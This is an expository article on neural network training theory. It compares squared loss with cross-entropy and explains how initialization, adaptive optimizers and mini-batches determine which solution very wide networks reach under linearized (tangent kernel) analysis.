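# Whether squared-loss analyses of neural network training hold for cross-entropy loss

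## The two losses and what makes squared loss easier to analyse

A neural network classifier computes one number for each class from its input. Training adjusts the network's parameters (its weights and biases) to reduce a loss, which measures how far those numbers are from what the correct label requires. Squared loss measures the squared distance between the numbers and a numerical target. Cross-entropy first converts the numbers into probabilities, then penalises a low probability on the correct class.

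Practitioners nearly always train image classifiers and language models with cross-entropy. (A language model is also a classifier, whose classes are the possible next tokens, which are words or word fragments.) Theorists have mostly worked with squared loss. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, object that the two losses "generate fundamentally different dynamics". Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, find the same mismatch in the theory of scaling laws, the formulas that predict how the loss falls as models and training runs grow. The mismatch matters most for one result of squared-loss theory. A large network can fit its training data perfectly in many ways, and the random starting weights and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) determine which one training finds.

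### From logits to a loss

The raw outputs of the network, one per class, are its logits. With $K$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}.$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class $y$, so it is about 0.41 if the first class is correct.

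Squared loss on the logits skips the softmax. The target $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (z_k - y_k)^2$. The same three logits give a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 1 + 0) = 1$. Half of that loss comes from the correct class's logit, which is above its target.

With two classes, a single logit $z$ is enough, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The probability of the positive class is the sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, and cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss, which is $-\log \sigma(z)$ for a positive example and $-\log(1 - \sigma(z))$ for a negative one. Many papers use labels $y \in \{+1, -1\}$ and write both cases as $\log(1 + e^{-yz})$.

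### Gradients and curvature

Gradient descent moves the parameters a small step at a time in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. By the chain rule, that direction depends on how the loss changes with the logits and on how the logits change with the parameters. The formula for the loss appears only in the first factor.

For squared loss, the derivative with respect to logit $k$ is $z_k - y_k$, output minus target. Cross-entropy can be written as $-z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The first term contributes $-1$ to the derivative when $k$ is the correct class and $0$ otherwise, and the second contributes $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_k$. The derivative is therefore $p_k - y_k$, predicted probability minus label. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) gives both gradients in this form and uses the fact that both losses are convex in the logits,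 so neither has a local minimum that is not global when the logits can vary freely. Both losses are generally far from convex in the network's parameters.

Both differences are residuals, the error signals that drive training. The squared-loss residual can take any value and grows in proportion to the distance from the target, while the cross-entropy residual always lies between $-1$ and $1$.

The curvature, or second derivative, of squared loss is 1 everywhere. For logistic loss it is $p(1-p)$, which peaks at one quarter when $p = 1/2$ and shrinks towards zero as the prediction becomes more confident. With $K$ classes, the second derivative with respect to logits $k$ and $j$ is $p_k(1 - p_k)$ when $k = j$ and $-p_k p_j$ otherwise, so it also depends on the current prediction.

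Suppose a two-class network gives a positive example a logit of 5, and the squared-loss target is 1. The network classifies the example correctly by a wide margin, but the squared loss is $\frac{1}{2} \cdot 4^2 = 8$, and its residual of 4 pushes the logit down. Under logistic loss, the predicted probability is 0.993, and the residual of about $-0.007$ still pushes the logit up. The squared-loss residual is about 600 times larger in magnitude.

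| Logit of a positive example | Squared loss: residual (target 1) | Squared loss: second derivative | Logistic loss: residual | Logistic loss: second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.27 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | −0.007 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | −0.00005 | 0.00005 |

When the logit $z$ is near zero, the logistic residual is approximately $-\frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{4} = \frac{1}{4}(z - 2)$, which is the residual of a squared loss with target 2, scaled by $\frac{1}{4}$. A network whose outputs start small therefore begins training under logistic loss much as it would under a suitably scaled squared loss, but the two losses behave less alike as the logits grow.

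### A finite minimum and an infinite one

Squared loss is zero when every logit equals its target, so a network that can fit all the targets exactly can reach zero loss at finite parameter values.

Cross-entropy is positive for every finite set of logits. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all the logits by a number larger than 1 raises the probability of every correct class and lowers the loss again. The loss therefore has no minimum at any finite point on data that the network can fit perfectly, and the logits grow without limit under continued training, though ever more slowly. Belkin (2021) points out in *Fit without fear* that the parameters eventually leave any ball of fixed radius around their starting point, so an argument that holds only inside such a ball cannot cover the whole of training. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear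 Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) found that some logits kept growing late in training on handwritten digits with cross-entropy, whereas squared-loss logits settled at their targets.

Cross-entropy makes logits grow without bound only where the model can fit the labels perfectly. If the same input appears in the data with a positive label nine times out of ten and a negative label once, the best probability is 0.9 and the best logit is $\log 9$, about 2.2. Such cases are common in text, since one context has many valid continuations. In language models, logits therefore grow without bound only where the model can memorise the data or where the next token is certain.

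### Squared loss on the probabilities

Some authors apply the squared loss to the softmax probabilities and penalise $\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2$. This loss differs from squared loss on the logits in almost every respect that matters here. It reaches zero only when the correct probability equals 1, so its minimum lies at infinity, as it does for cross-entropy. Its gradient carries extra factors from the softmax, which nearly vanish when the network is confidently wrong. For a positive example with a logit of $-5$, the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the logit is $-0.99$, close to its limit of $-1$. The gradient of the two-class squared loss, $\frac{1}{2}(1 - \sigma(z))^2$, is only $-0.007$.

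Tsiolis and colleagues derived learning times for a simple model, a linear classifier with $K$ classes of unequal frequency and no noise, trained in continuous time from zero weights. With squared loss on the logits, each class follows its own linear equation, the error decays exponentially, and the time needed to learn a class of frequency $\pi$ is proportional to $1/\pi$. With cross-entropy, the time is proportional to $(\log K)/\pi$, because the probability of the correct class has to rise from its initial value of $1/K$. With squared loss on the probabilities, the speed of learning is multiplied by a further factor of $\frac{K}{K-1}\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. This factor equals $1/K$ at the start, and the learning time rises to the order of $K/\pi$. For a thousand classes, that is more than a hundred times the cross-entropy time, up to constants. Results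 about one version of squared loss therefore do not transfer to the other. From here on, "squared loss" means the loss on the logits unless stated otherwise.

### Many solutions, and the network as a linear model

A network is overparameterized when it has more parameters than it needs to fit the training data. Belkin describes fitting as solving a system of equations, with one equation for each training example and the parameters as unknowns. When there are more unknowns than equations, the solutions generally form a surface instead of a single point.

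Under squared loss, the solution that training reaches can depend on the starting weights and the optimizer, even with two parameters and one training example. Suppose the model's output is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and the example is $x = (1, 2)$ with target 1. Every pair of weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$ has zero error. Gradient descent moves the weights only along the direction $(1, 2)$, so from a start at zero it ends at $(0.2, 0.4)$, the solution with the smallest weights. From a start at $(2, -1)$ it ends at $(2.2, -0.6)$. AdaGrad, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by the size of its past gradients, gives both weights equal steps here and goes from zero to $(\frac{1}{3}, \frac{1}{3})$. All three solutions fit the training example exactly, but on the new input $(1, 0)$ they predict 0.2, 2.2 and 0.33. Under logistic loss the weights would keep growing, so training procedures have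 to be compared by either the direction in which the weights grow or the weights at the point where someone stopped the run.

Real networks are not linear in their parameters, but theorists can often treat them as if they were. The linearized network replaces the network's output $f(x; \theta)$ by its first-order approximation around the starting parameters $\theta_0$:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x; \theta) = f(x; \theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x; \theta_0) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0).$$

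This function is linear in the parameters, as in the two-weight example, with the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x; \theta_0)$ taking the place of the input. The function can still depend on the input $x$ in a complicated way.

The tangent kernel is the inner product of two such gradients, $K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x')$. It gives the amount by which a training step on input $x'$ changes the output at $x$. For a network with a single output and very small steps, the output evolves as

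$$\frac{d f(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i K(x, x_i)\, r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the residual on training example $i$ and $t$ is training time. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced this kernel and proved that, as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, it tends to a fixed limit at initialization and stays there during training, provided that the accumulated residual remains bounded. Lee and colleagues explain how a network can learn with a constant kernel: each individual weight moves by a vanishing amount, yet the many small movements add up to a finite change in the output.

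The kernel here is that of the logits. Belkin shows that applying a nonlinear function such as softmax to the output stops the kernel from being constant, however wide the network is. Theorists who study cross-entropy therefore count the softmax as part of the loss and leave the network's last layer linear.

Training is lazy when the network behaves like its linearized version throughout. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) introduced the term in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* and attributed the effect more to scale than to width. If the output of almost any model starts at zero and is multiplied by a large factor, the parameters need to move only slightly to fit the data, and the gradients hardly change over so short a distance. They also found that convolutional networks for image recognition performed worse in the lazy regime, and doubted that lazy training explains the success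 of neural networks.

Feature learning is the opposite case, in which the internal representation, and with it the tangent kernel, changes substantially during training. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) adds a stricter definition, under which a network learns useful features only if its kernel becomes better aligned with the task during training. The same finite network can show either behaviour. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), scaling the output down promotes feature learning and scaling it up makes training lazy.

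### Why theorists chose squared loss, and what they left open

With a fixed kernel and squared loss, the residual in the equation above is $f(x_i) - y_i$ and the equation is linear. The error then splits into independent components, each of which decays exponentially at its own rate. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the output at any moment of training, using only the starting outputs and the kernel, so there is no need to run the training. Under cross-entropy the residual is $\sigma(f(x_i)) - y_i$. The equation is then nonlinear even when the kernel is constant, and no comparable general formula exists.

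Squared loss also simplifies models that do learn features. Garrod and colleagues compare two-layer linear networks under both losses. The equations differ only in that cross-entropy has the softmax of the logits where squared loss has the logits themselves. From a suitable initialization, the squared-loss equations separate into independent pairs that can be solved by hand, while the softmax couples all the cross-entropy equations.

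The constant curvature of squared loss also helps with proofs. Many convergence arguments, including the one Chizat and colleagues use to follow lazy training to convergence, need a loss whose curvature never falls below some positive number. Cross-entropy does not meet this condition, because its curvature shrinks toward zero as the network gains confidence and is exactly zero in the direction that raises all logits equally, since softmax ignores such a shift. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) has to project out that direction to compare a network with its linearized version. *Product-Stability* (2026), a study of gradient descent with large steps, attributes the popularity of squared loss among theorists to its tractability. Belkin also defends squared loss on practical grounds, citing experiments in which classifiers reach similar accuracy with either loss, but similar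 accuracy does not establish whether the two losses select the same solution.

In *Which Minimizer Does My Neural Network Converge To?*, Nonnenmacher, Reeb and Steinwart (2020) proved that, for very wide networks trained with squared loss, the size of the initial weights and the choice of an adaptive optimizer change the solution that training reaches. They did not prove this for cross-entropy, but they believed that "the same effects" appear there and ran an experiment on telling handwritten zeros from ones. They also left open how the features a network learns from its data contribute to these effects.

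Squared-loss analyses could hold for some aspects of cross-entropy training and not for others. The two losses may move a network along nearly the same path at first, while the logits are small, and still lead it to different endpoints. In a lazy network, the kernel is set before training begins, so the loss has almost no influence on the features. In a network that learns features, the residuals determine how the kernel changes, and a residual of 4 that lowers a logit will change the kernel differently from a residual of 0.007 that raises the logit.

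## What squared-loss theory proves about initialization and optimizer

The exact solution for a linearized network under squared loss takes a few lines of algebra and shows most of what Nonnenmacher and colleagues proved about initialization and optimizers.

### The path of training

Take a network with one output, $N$ training examples and $P$ parameters. Write $\phi(x) = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ for the row of $P$ derivatives that the linearized network uses as the features of input $x$. The matrix $\Phi$ has one such row for each training example, $y$ holds the targets, and $r_t$ holds the residuals after $t$ steps. With the loss $\frac{1}{2N}\|r_t\|^2$ and step size $\eta$, one step of gradient descent is

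$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{N}\Phi^\top r_t .$$

The model is linear in its parameters, so a change in the parameters changes the training outputs by $\Phi$ times that change. The residuals therefore obey

$$r_{t+1} = \left(I - \frac{\eta}{N}K\right) r_t, \qquad K = \Phi\Phi^\top,$$

where $K$ is the tangent kernel for every pair of training inputs. $K$ never changes, so $t$ steps multiply the residuals by the same matrix $t$ times, and $r_t = (I - \frac{\eta}{N}K)^t r_0$.

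An eigenvector of $K$ is a pattern of errors across the training set that $K$ only rescales, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scaling factor. $K$ has $N$ orthogonal eigenvectors, and every set of residuals is a sum of components along them. Each training step multiplies the component along the $k$-th eigenvector by $1 - \eta\lambda_k/N$, regardless of the other components. For small steps, this is approximately exponential decay, $e^{-\eta\lambda_k t/N}$. If all the eigenvalues are positive and $\eta$ is below $2N/\lambda_{\max}$, every component goes to zero.

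Suppose there are two training examples with

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

the outputs start at 0, and the targets are 3 and 1. The eigenvectors are $(1,1)$, with eigenvalue 3, and $(1,-1)$, with eigenvalue 1. The starting residuals $(-3,-1)$ are $-2$ times the first plus $-1$ times the second. Measure time so that each part decays as $e^{-\lambda t}$. At $t = 1$ the shared part of the error has shrunk by 95% and the part that distinguishes the two examples by only 63%. The outputs are then 2.53 and 1.27, so the second has overshot its target and comes back only as the slower part decays. If the two inputs were more alike, with 1.9 in place of 1 in the kernel, the eigenvalues would be 3.9 and 0.1, and the network would learn to tell the examples apart 39 times more slowly than it learned what they share.

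A wide enough network follows nearly the same training path as its linearized version. Lee and colleagues proved that, below a critical step size set by the kernel's largest and smallest eigenvalues, the outputs of a network with $m$ neurons per hidden layer and its linearized version differ by at most order $1/\sqrt{m}$ throughout training. Theorems about the final solution need a bound like this, because one that loosened over time would cover only the early path.

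### The endpoint and the trace of the starting weights

Adding up all the steps gives a geometric series in $I - \frac{\eta}{N}K$, whose sum is $\frac{N}{\eta}K^{-1}$. The step size cancels, and the parameters end at

$$\theta_\infty = \theta_0 + \Phi^\top K^{-1}(y - f_0),$$

where $f_0$ holds the starting outputs on the training inputs. Let $k(x) = \phi(x)\Phi^\top$ be the row of kernel values between an input $x$ and the training inputs. The final output at $x$ is then

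$$f_\infty(x) = k(x)K^{-1}y + \left[\,f_0(x) - k(x)K^{-1}f_0\,\right].$$

The first term is the minimum-norm interpolator, the function $\phi(x)w$ with the smallest $w$ that fits every training example. Gradient descent finds it because each step adds a combination of the rows of $\Phi$, so the total parameter change stays in the span of those rows. Any other change that fits the data differs from this one by a vector orthogonal to every row, which makes the change longer without affecting the training outputs.

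The bracketed term is the remaining effect of the initialization: the starting function minus the function that the same kernel would fit to the starting outputs. It equals zero at every training input, so it does not affect the training loss. *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* (2019) had already derived this decomposition and pointed out that, with a limited number of examples, the term generally adds to the error on new data. Lee and colleagues showed that, in the infinite-width limit, the outputs across random initializations follow a Gaussian distribution throughout training, and that its mean after training is the minimum-norm interpolator. Averaging the predictions of many separately initialized networks therefore removes the term.

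The first theorem of Nonnenmacher and colleagues expresses the leftover directly in terms of the starting weights. It concerns networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. With $L$ layers of weights, and biases that start at zero, it follows that $f(x;\theta_0) = \frac{1}{L}\phi(x)\theta_0$. The trained network is then

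$$f(x) = k(x)K^{-1}y + \frac{1}{L}\,\phi(x)(I - P_\Phi)\,\theta_0 + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\right),$$

where $P_\Phi$ projects onto the span of the training features. The part of the initialization inside that span disappears during training, and the part at right angles to it stays where it was.

In a linear model with two weights and one training example, the starting weights can change test predictions without changing the final training fit. With features $(2,1)$ and target 5, the kernel is the single number $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$, so a step size of 0.1 halves the residual at every step. From $(0,0)$, the weights go to $(1, 0.5)$, then $(1.5, 0.75)$, and converge to $(2,1)$. The start $(1,-2)$ also gives an output of 0, so gradient descent makes the same updates and converges to $(3,-1)$. All of that start remains in the solution because it is at right angles to $(2,1)$. Both solutions give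 5 on the training example, but at the test input $(1,0)$ the first predicts 2 and the second 3. Starting from $(10,-20)$ leads to a prediction of 12 there.

In this model the leftover grows in proportion to the starting weights. In a deep network it grows faster, because the features grow too. Nonnenmacher and colleagues multiply the weights of every layer by a common initialization scale $\sigma$, which multiplies the features by $\sigma^L$. The minimum-norm interpolator does not change, since $k(x)$ and $K$ grow by the same factor, but the leftover grows as $\sigma^L$. Their second theorem turns this into bounds on the test error. Write $E$ for the trained network's squared loss on a fixed test set and $E_{\text{int}}$ for that of the minimum-norm interpolator. With high probability,

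$$\sigma^L J - \sqrt{E_{\text{int}}} - O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt m}\right) \;\le\; \sqrt{E} \;\le\; \sqrt{E_{\text{int}}} + O\!\left(\sigma^L + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt m}\right),$$

where $J$ is positive and does not depend on $\sigma$. In a network with three layers of weights, halving $\sigma$ cuts the leftover's contribution to the root error by a factor of eight. If the biases also start at random values, $\sigma$ replaces $\sigma^L$ in both bounds.

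The lower bound is informative only when $\sigma^L J$ is larger than the interpolator's own root error, because otherwise its left-hand side is negative. The theorem therefore shows that a large initialization harms predictions and that a small one brings the network close to the interpolator, but it bounds the range between them only loosely. However, $\sigma$ cannot simply go to zero, because the theorem requires a wider network as $\sigma$ falls, and very small weights make training slow. Nonnenmacher and colleagues instead propose retraining from the same random draw with successively smaller $\sigma$ until the held-out loss stops falling.

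Chen, Li and Lin (2024) showed in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* that starting from a random function gives the same test error as starting from zero and learning the true function minus that random function. The random function is rougher than the functions the kernel fits easily. For $n$ examples spread evenly over a sphere, the error therefore falls no faster than about $n^{-3/(d+3)}$, where $d$ is the input dimension, however smooth the true function is. At that rate, halving the error when $d = 10$ takes about twenty times as much data.

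The usual remedy is mirrored initialization, in which two copies of the network start with identical weights and the output is their scaled difference. The output starts at exactly zero, so there is no leftover from initialization, and training can still move the two copies apart. On simulated data with 5 and 10 input dimensions, Chen and colleagues found that error fell faster with more data for mirrored networks than for randomly initialized ones. They also took the slow rate as a sign that kernel theory is incomplete, since randomly initialized networks do well on images with thousands of input dimensions.

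### Optimizers that rescale each parameter

Adaptive optimizers multiply the gradient by a matrix $D_t$ before each step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta D_t \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_t).$$

Plain gradient descent has $D_t = I$. In AdaGrad, $D_t$ is diagonal, and each entry is the inverse square root of the sum of that parameter's squared gradients so far. RMSProp and Adam replace the sum with a running average.

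If $D_t$ is a constant matrix $D$, the derivation above goes through with $\Phi D \Phi^\top$ in place of $K$, and the parameters end at

$$\theta_\infty = \theta_0 + D\Phi^\top(\Phi D\Phi^\top)^{-1}(y - f_0).$$

*To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization* (Vaswani, Babanezhad et al., 2020) proves this formula for linear regression. It also proves that the optimizer, starting from zero, finds the exact fit with the smallest $\theta^\top D^{-1}\theta$. Changing a parameter with a large entry in $D$ adds less to this quantity, so the solution relies more on such parameters. Gradient descent interpolates with the kernel $\phi(x)\phi(x')^\top$ and the adaptive method with $\phi(x)D\phi(x')^\top$.

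In the two-weight example, the first gradient from $(0,0)$ is $(-10,-5)$, and AdaGrad divides its two entries by 10 and 5. Every later gradient is a multiple of the first, so the two weights take equal steps and end where $2w + w = 5$, at $(\frac{5}{3},\frac{5}{3})$. Among all solutions, this one minimises $2w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which is about 8.3 there and 9 at $(2,1)$. But the ordinary squared length is larger at AdaGrad's solution, about 5.6 compared with 5 at $(2,1)$.

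| Optimizer and start | Final weights | Output at the training input (2, 1) | Output at the test input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 5 | 2 |
| Gradient descent from (1, −2) | (3, −1) | 5 | 3 |
| AdaGrad from (0, 0) | (5/3, 5/3) | 5 | 5/3 |

Nonnenmacher and colleagues' third theorem extends the closed form to very wide networks whose adaptive matrix may vary. Let $A_t = D_{t-1}\Phi^\top(\Phi D_{t-1}\Phi^\top)^{-1}$, and let $M_t$ be the matrix that gives the part of the initial error removed by step $t$. Up to an error of order $1/\sqrt m$, the output is

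$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + \phi(x)A_tM_t(y - f_0) + \phi(x)\sum_{v=2}^{t}(A_{v-1} - A_v)M_{v-1}(y - f_0).$$

The second term interpolates with the current matrix, and the sum accounts for the earlier ones. When $D_t$ changes, the corrections the network already made with the old matrix stay in the weights. Neither the choice of matrix nor its history can be seen on the training inputs, because $\Phi A_t = I$ there and the sum vanishes. A smaller initialization shrinks the leftover, but the adaptive method still interpolates with a different kernel.

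Some rescalings leave the solution unchanged. In *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime*, Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2026) proved for linear models that smoothed versions of normalized gradient descent and gradient clipping reach the same solution as gradient descent, at any batch size. Both methods multiply the whole gradient by a single number, so the steps remain combinations of the rows of $\Phi$. Vaswani and colleagues showed the same for versions of AdaGrad and Adam that use a full matrix. The commonly used versions rescale each parameter separately, which takes the weights out of the span of those rows.

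For an update that resembles Adam without momentum, Ghane and colleagues found that the endpoint also depends on the step size. In an exact calculation with a related rule, using features $(1,2)$, target 0 and initial weights $(1,1)$, the weights ended at $\left(\frac{2+2\eta}{5}, -\frac{1+\eta}{5}\right)$ for step sizes $\eta$ between about 0.093 and 0.130. At $\eta = 0.1$ this endpoint is $(0.44, -0.22)$, while gradient descent reaches $(0.4, -0.2)$ at any step size small enough to converge. The difference is small, but it shows that the data, initial weights and choice of optimizer are not always enough to determine the endpoint.

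Researchers observed that adaptive methods find other solutions before the theory of wide networks existed. In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) showed that, for linear models trained with squared loss, stochastic gradient descent started at zero finds the minimum-norm solution, with or without momentum. They also identified a special case in which AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam all end at a multiple of the vector of signs of $\Phi^\top y$. The two-weight example is an instance of this case, with signs $(1,1)$.

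They then built a data set on which this solution fails. The first feature of each example is its label, $+1$ or $-1$, and the next two features always equal 1. Each remaining feature occurs in only one example, with one such feature for each positive example and five for each negative one. If positive examples are in the majority, the adaptive methods give the first three features the same positive weight $\tau$. A new example then receives the output $\tau(y+2)$, which is positive for either label, so every new example is classified as positive. The minimum-norm solution makes no mistakes on the same data.

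Wilson and colleagues chose this data set to show the effect at its most extreme. The result for wide networks needs no special data, but it also does not establish that adaptive methods predict worse. *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020) reports simulations in which AdaGrad-like methods and Adam did not reach the minimum-norm solution and, more often than not, predicted better than gradient descent. *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (2020) compares gradient descent with natural gradient descent, which rescales the gradient by an estimate of the model's curvature. Gradient descent predicts better when the labels are clean and the true parameters line up with the directions in which the data vary most, while natural gradient descent can predict better when the labels are noisy or the alignment is poor. In general, the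 theory proves that the choice of optimizer affects predictions on new inputs, but which optimizer predicts better depends on the problem.

### Mini-batches

Most training uses a mini-batch, a small random part of the data, at each step. For plain gradient descent under squared loss, this leaves the solution essentially unchanged. Each mini-batch gradient is a combination of that batch's rows of $\Phi$, so the parameters stay within the starting point plus the span of all the rows, which contains only one exact fit. The mini-batch noise dies away on its own because every residual, and so every mini-batch gradient, is zero at an exact fit. The fourth theorem of Nonnenmacher and colleagues states this for wide networks. If the adaptive matrix is constant, mini-batch and full-data training give outputs that differ by at most the order of $1/\sqrt m$, for any batch size. The proof treats the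 choice of mini-batch as another matrix multiplying the full gradient and shows that this matrix cancels out of the endpoint.

The cancellation fails when the adaptive matrix changes during training. The final outputs then differ by an amount that depends on the batch size and the path of the weights. For example, suppose two examples produce gradients of $+3$ and $-3$ for the same parameter. On the full data set the gradients cancel, and AdaGrad adds nothing to that parameter's sum of squares. If AdaGrad processes one example at a time, it adds $9 + 9 = 18$, and the parameter takes smaller steps from then on. The batch size therefore changes the adaptive matrix, which changes the kernel.

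### What the theorems assume

All four theorems require the hidden layers to be wider than some polynomial in the number of training examples, $1/\sigma$, $1/\lambda_0$ and $1/\delta$. $\delta$ is the probability that the result fails for the random starting weights, and $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel on the training data. $\lambda_0$ is positive if no two training inputs are parallel, but nearly identical inputs make it very small. Nonnenmacher and colleagues do not compute the polynomial, so we can't check whether a particular network is wide enough. The theorems also assume fully connected networks with one output and small steps. The statements about endpoints also assume that training continues to zero error.

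Linear behaviour extends beyond what the proofs guarantee. Lee and colleagues trained a wide residual network (a convolutional design with shortcut connections between layers) on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with squared loss, and its outputs and accuracy closely followed those of its linearized version. The network had 1,024 channels per layer, far fewer than the number of images. They found that the gap between a network and its linearized version grows with the size of the data set and shrinks with width. For networks whose features change more, Nonnenmacher and colleagues linearize around a later point in training, and they support their theorems with experiments on small image data sets.

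The theorem on adaptive optimizers also assumes that the matrices $D_t$ concentrate, meaning that at every step they stay within a distance of order $1/\sqrt m$ of one fixed matrix, relative to their largest size. Nonnenmacher and colleagues call this "quite restrictive", and AdaGrad does not meet it in an ordinary run. With small steps, its second gradient is almost equal to its first, so the sum of squares doubles and the entries of $D_t$ fall by nearly 30% in one step, however wide the network is. In the one-example case this does no harm, because all the entries shrink by the same factor, which amounts to a smaller step size. With many examples, the entries can shrink by different amounts. The theorem as stated then does not cover AdaGrad, although the theorem's formula still describes what would happen if the network remained linear.

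Yang and Littwin (2023), in *Tensor Programs IVb*, derived the infinite-width limit for Adam and similar optimizers without assuming concentration. They found the same two regimes as for gradient descent, one where features change and one where they do not. In the second regime, the output's gradients with respect to the parameters stay fixed, as in the linearized network, but the optimizer acts nonlinearly on each parameter's loss gradient. The output therefore no longer changes in proportion to the errors, and the errors no longer split into eigenvectors that decay independently, even under squared loss. The limit holds for a fixed number of training steps, so it describes the path of training but does not identify the final solution.

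### When there is only one solution

None of these effects appears when a single set of parameters minimises the loss. Suppose the two-weight model has a second example, with features $(1,0)$ and target 4. The equations $2w_1 + w_2 = 5$ and $w_1 = 4$ have one solution, $(4,-3)$. Gradient descent from any start ends there, and so does AdaGrad if it converges to zero error. The two rows of $\Phi$ span the plane, so the weights that reach zero error cannot depend on the starting weights or the optimizer.

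With more examples than parameters an exact fit usually does not exist, but the least-squares solution is still unique provided that the features are independent. It is

$$\theta_\infty = (\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top y$$

for a model that is linear in its weights, such as the two-weight one. The formula contains neither $\theta_0$ nor $D$. An optimizer with an invertible matrix can stop only where the gradient is zero, and the gradient is zero at this one point. The matrix changes the route and the speed of training, and nothing else. Nonnenmacher and colleagues proved the corresponding result for linearized networks with fewer parameters than examples. It does not extend to real networks of that size, which do not stay close to their linearized versions and can have several minima.

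## Whether very wide networks stay close to linear models under cross-entropy

Nonnenmacher and colleagues could work out what a wide network converges to because, under squared loss, it stays close to its linearized version throughout training. Under cross-entropy, the network and its linearized version stay close for any fixed training time, but not if training continues indefinitely. They do stay close indefinitely if the training objective has its minimum at finite logits.

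### The linearized network's equation

With two classes and very small steps, a linearized network's outputs $f_t$ on the training inputs change as

$$\frac{d f_t}{dt} = -K\,(\sigma(f_t) - y),$$

where $y$ holds the labels, 0 or 1, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ acts on each output separately. The kernel $K$ is the same as under squared loss.

Because of the sigmoid, the error doesn't split into components that evolve independently. Suppose a two-example kernel has entries 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it, and both examples are positive. If the outputs are 2 and 2, each residual is $-0.12$ and the average output rises at a rate of 0.36. If the outputs are 0 and 4, the average is still 2, but the residuals are $-0.5$ and $-0.018$ and the average rises at 0.78. The two rates would be equal under squared loss, but under cross-entropy the rate also depends on how far apart the outputs are.

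Lee and colleagues therefore solved the differential equation with a standard numerical solver. With more than two classes, the softmax also couples the logits, even though the kernel of a very wide network is zero between classes.

With a single training example the equation does have a solution, and it shows how the two losses differ late in training. If the kernel is 1, the label is positive and the output starts at 0, the output satisfies

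$$f_t + e^{f_t} = t + 1.$$

Under cross-entropy, the output reaches 2.18 at $t = 10$, 4.57 at $t = 100$ and 6.90 at $t = 1000$, so it grows roughly as $\log t$. Under squared loss with target 1, it is within 0.0001 of the target by $t = 10$. Jacot and colleagues' constant-kernel theorem requires the accumulated residual to stay bounded. In this example it never exceeds 1 under squared loss, but under cross-entropy it equals the output and so grows without limit.

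### A guarantee for any fixed training time

Cross-entropy residuals are at most 1 in size, which limits how fast the parameters can move, so after training for a time $T$ they are at most some multiple of $T$ away from where they started. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* restates a result of Liu, Zhu and Belkin that, inside a ball of any fixed radius around the starting parameters, the output's gradient with respect to the parameters changes at a rate of at most order $(\log m)^c/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the layer width and $c$ depends only on the architecture. For any chosen $T$, a wide enough network therefore keeps an almost constant kernel until $T$. Because cross-entropy is convex in the logits, small errors in the kernel add up over time but do not compound, and the outputs stay close to those of the linearized network.

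Together, these bounds imply that the two sets of outputs differ by at most order $T^3(\log m)^c/\sqrt m$ after training for time $T$. The true gap is probably much smaller, because the calculation assumes that no residual shrinks during training.

Under cross-entropy with ordinary labels, the width needed to keep a network close to its linear model therefore depends on how long it is trained. Under squared loss, a single width is enough for all training times because the parameters move only a finite total distance.

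Lee and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 2,048 units on 50,000 handwritten digits, using cross-entropy, momentum and mini-batches of 64. Its outputs, loss and accuracy stayed close to those of its linearized version. In a second experiment, a four-layer network learned to tell two classes of CIFAR-10 images apart. Its logits eventually moved away from the linearized ones, but later in wider networks. The late gap was largest where the two models had already separated before the logits began to grow steadily.

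### Temperature and the time at which a network leaves the linear regime

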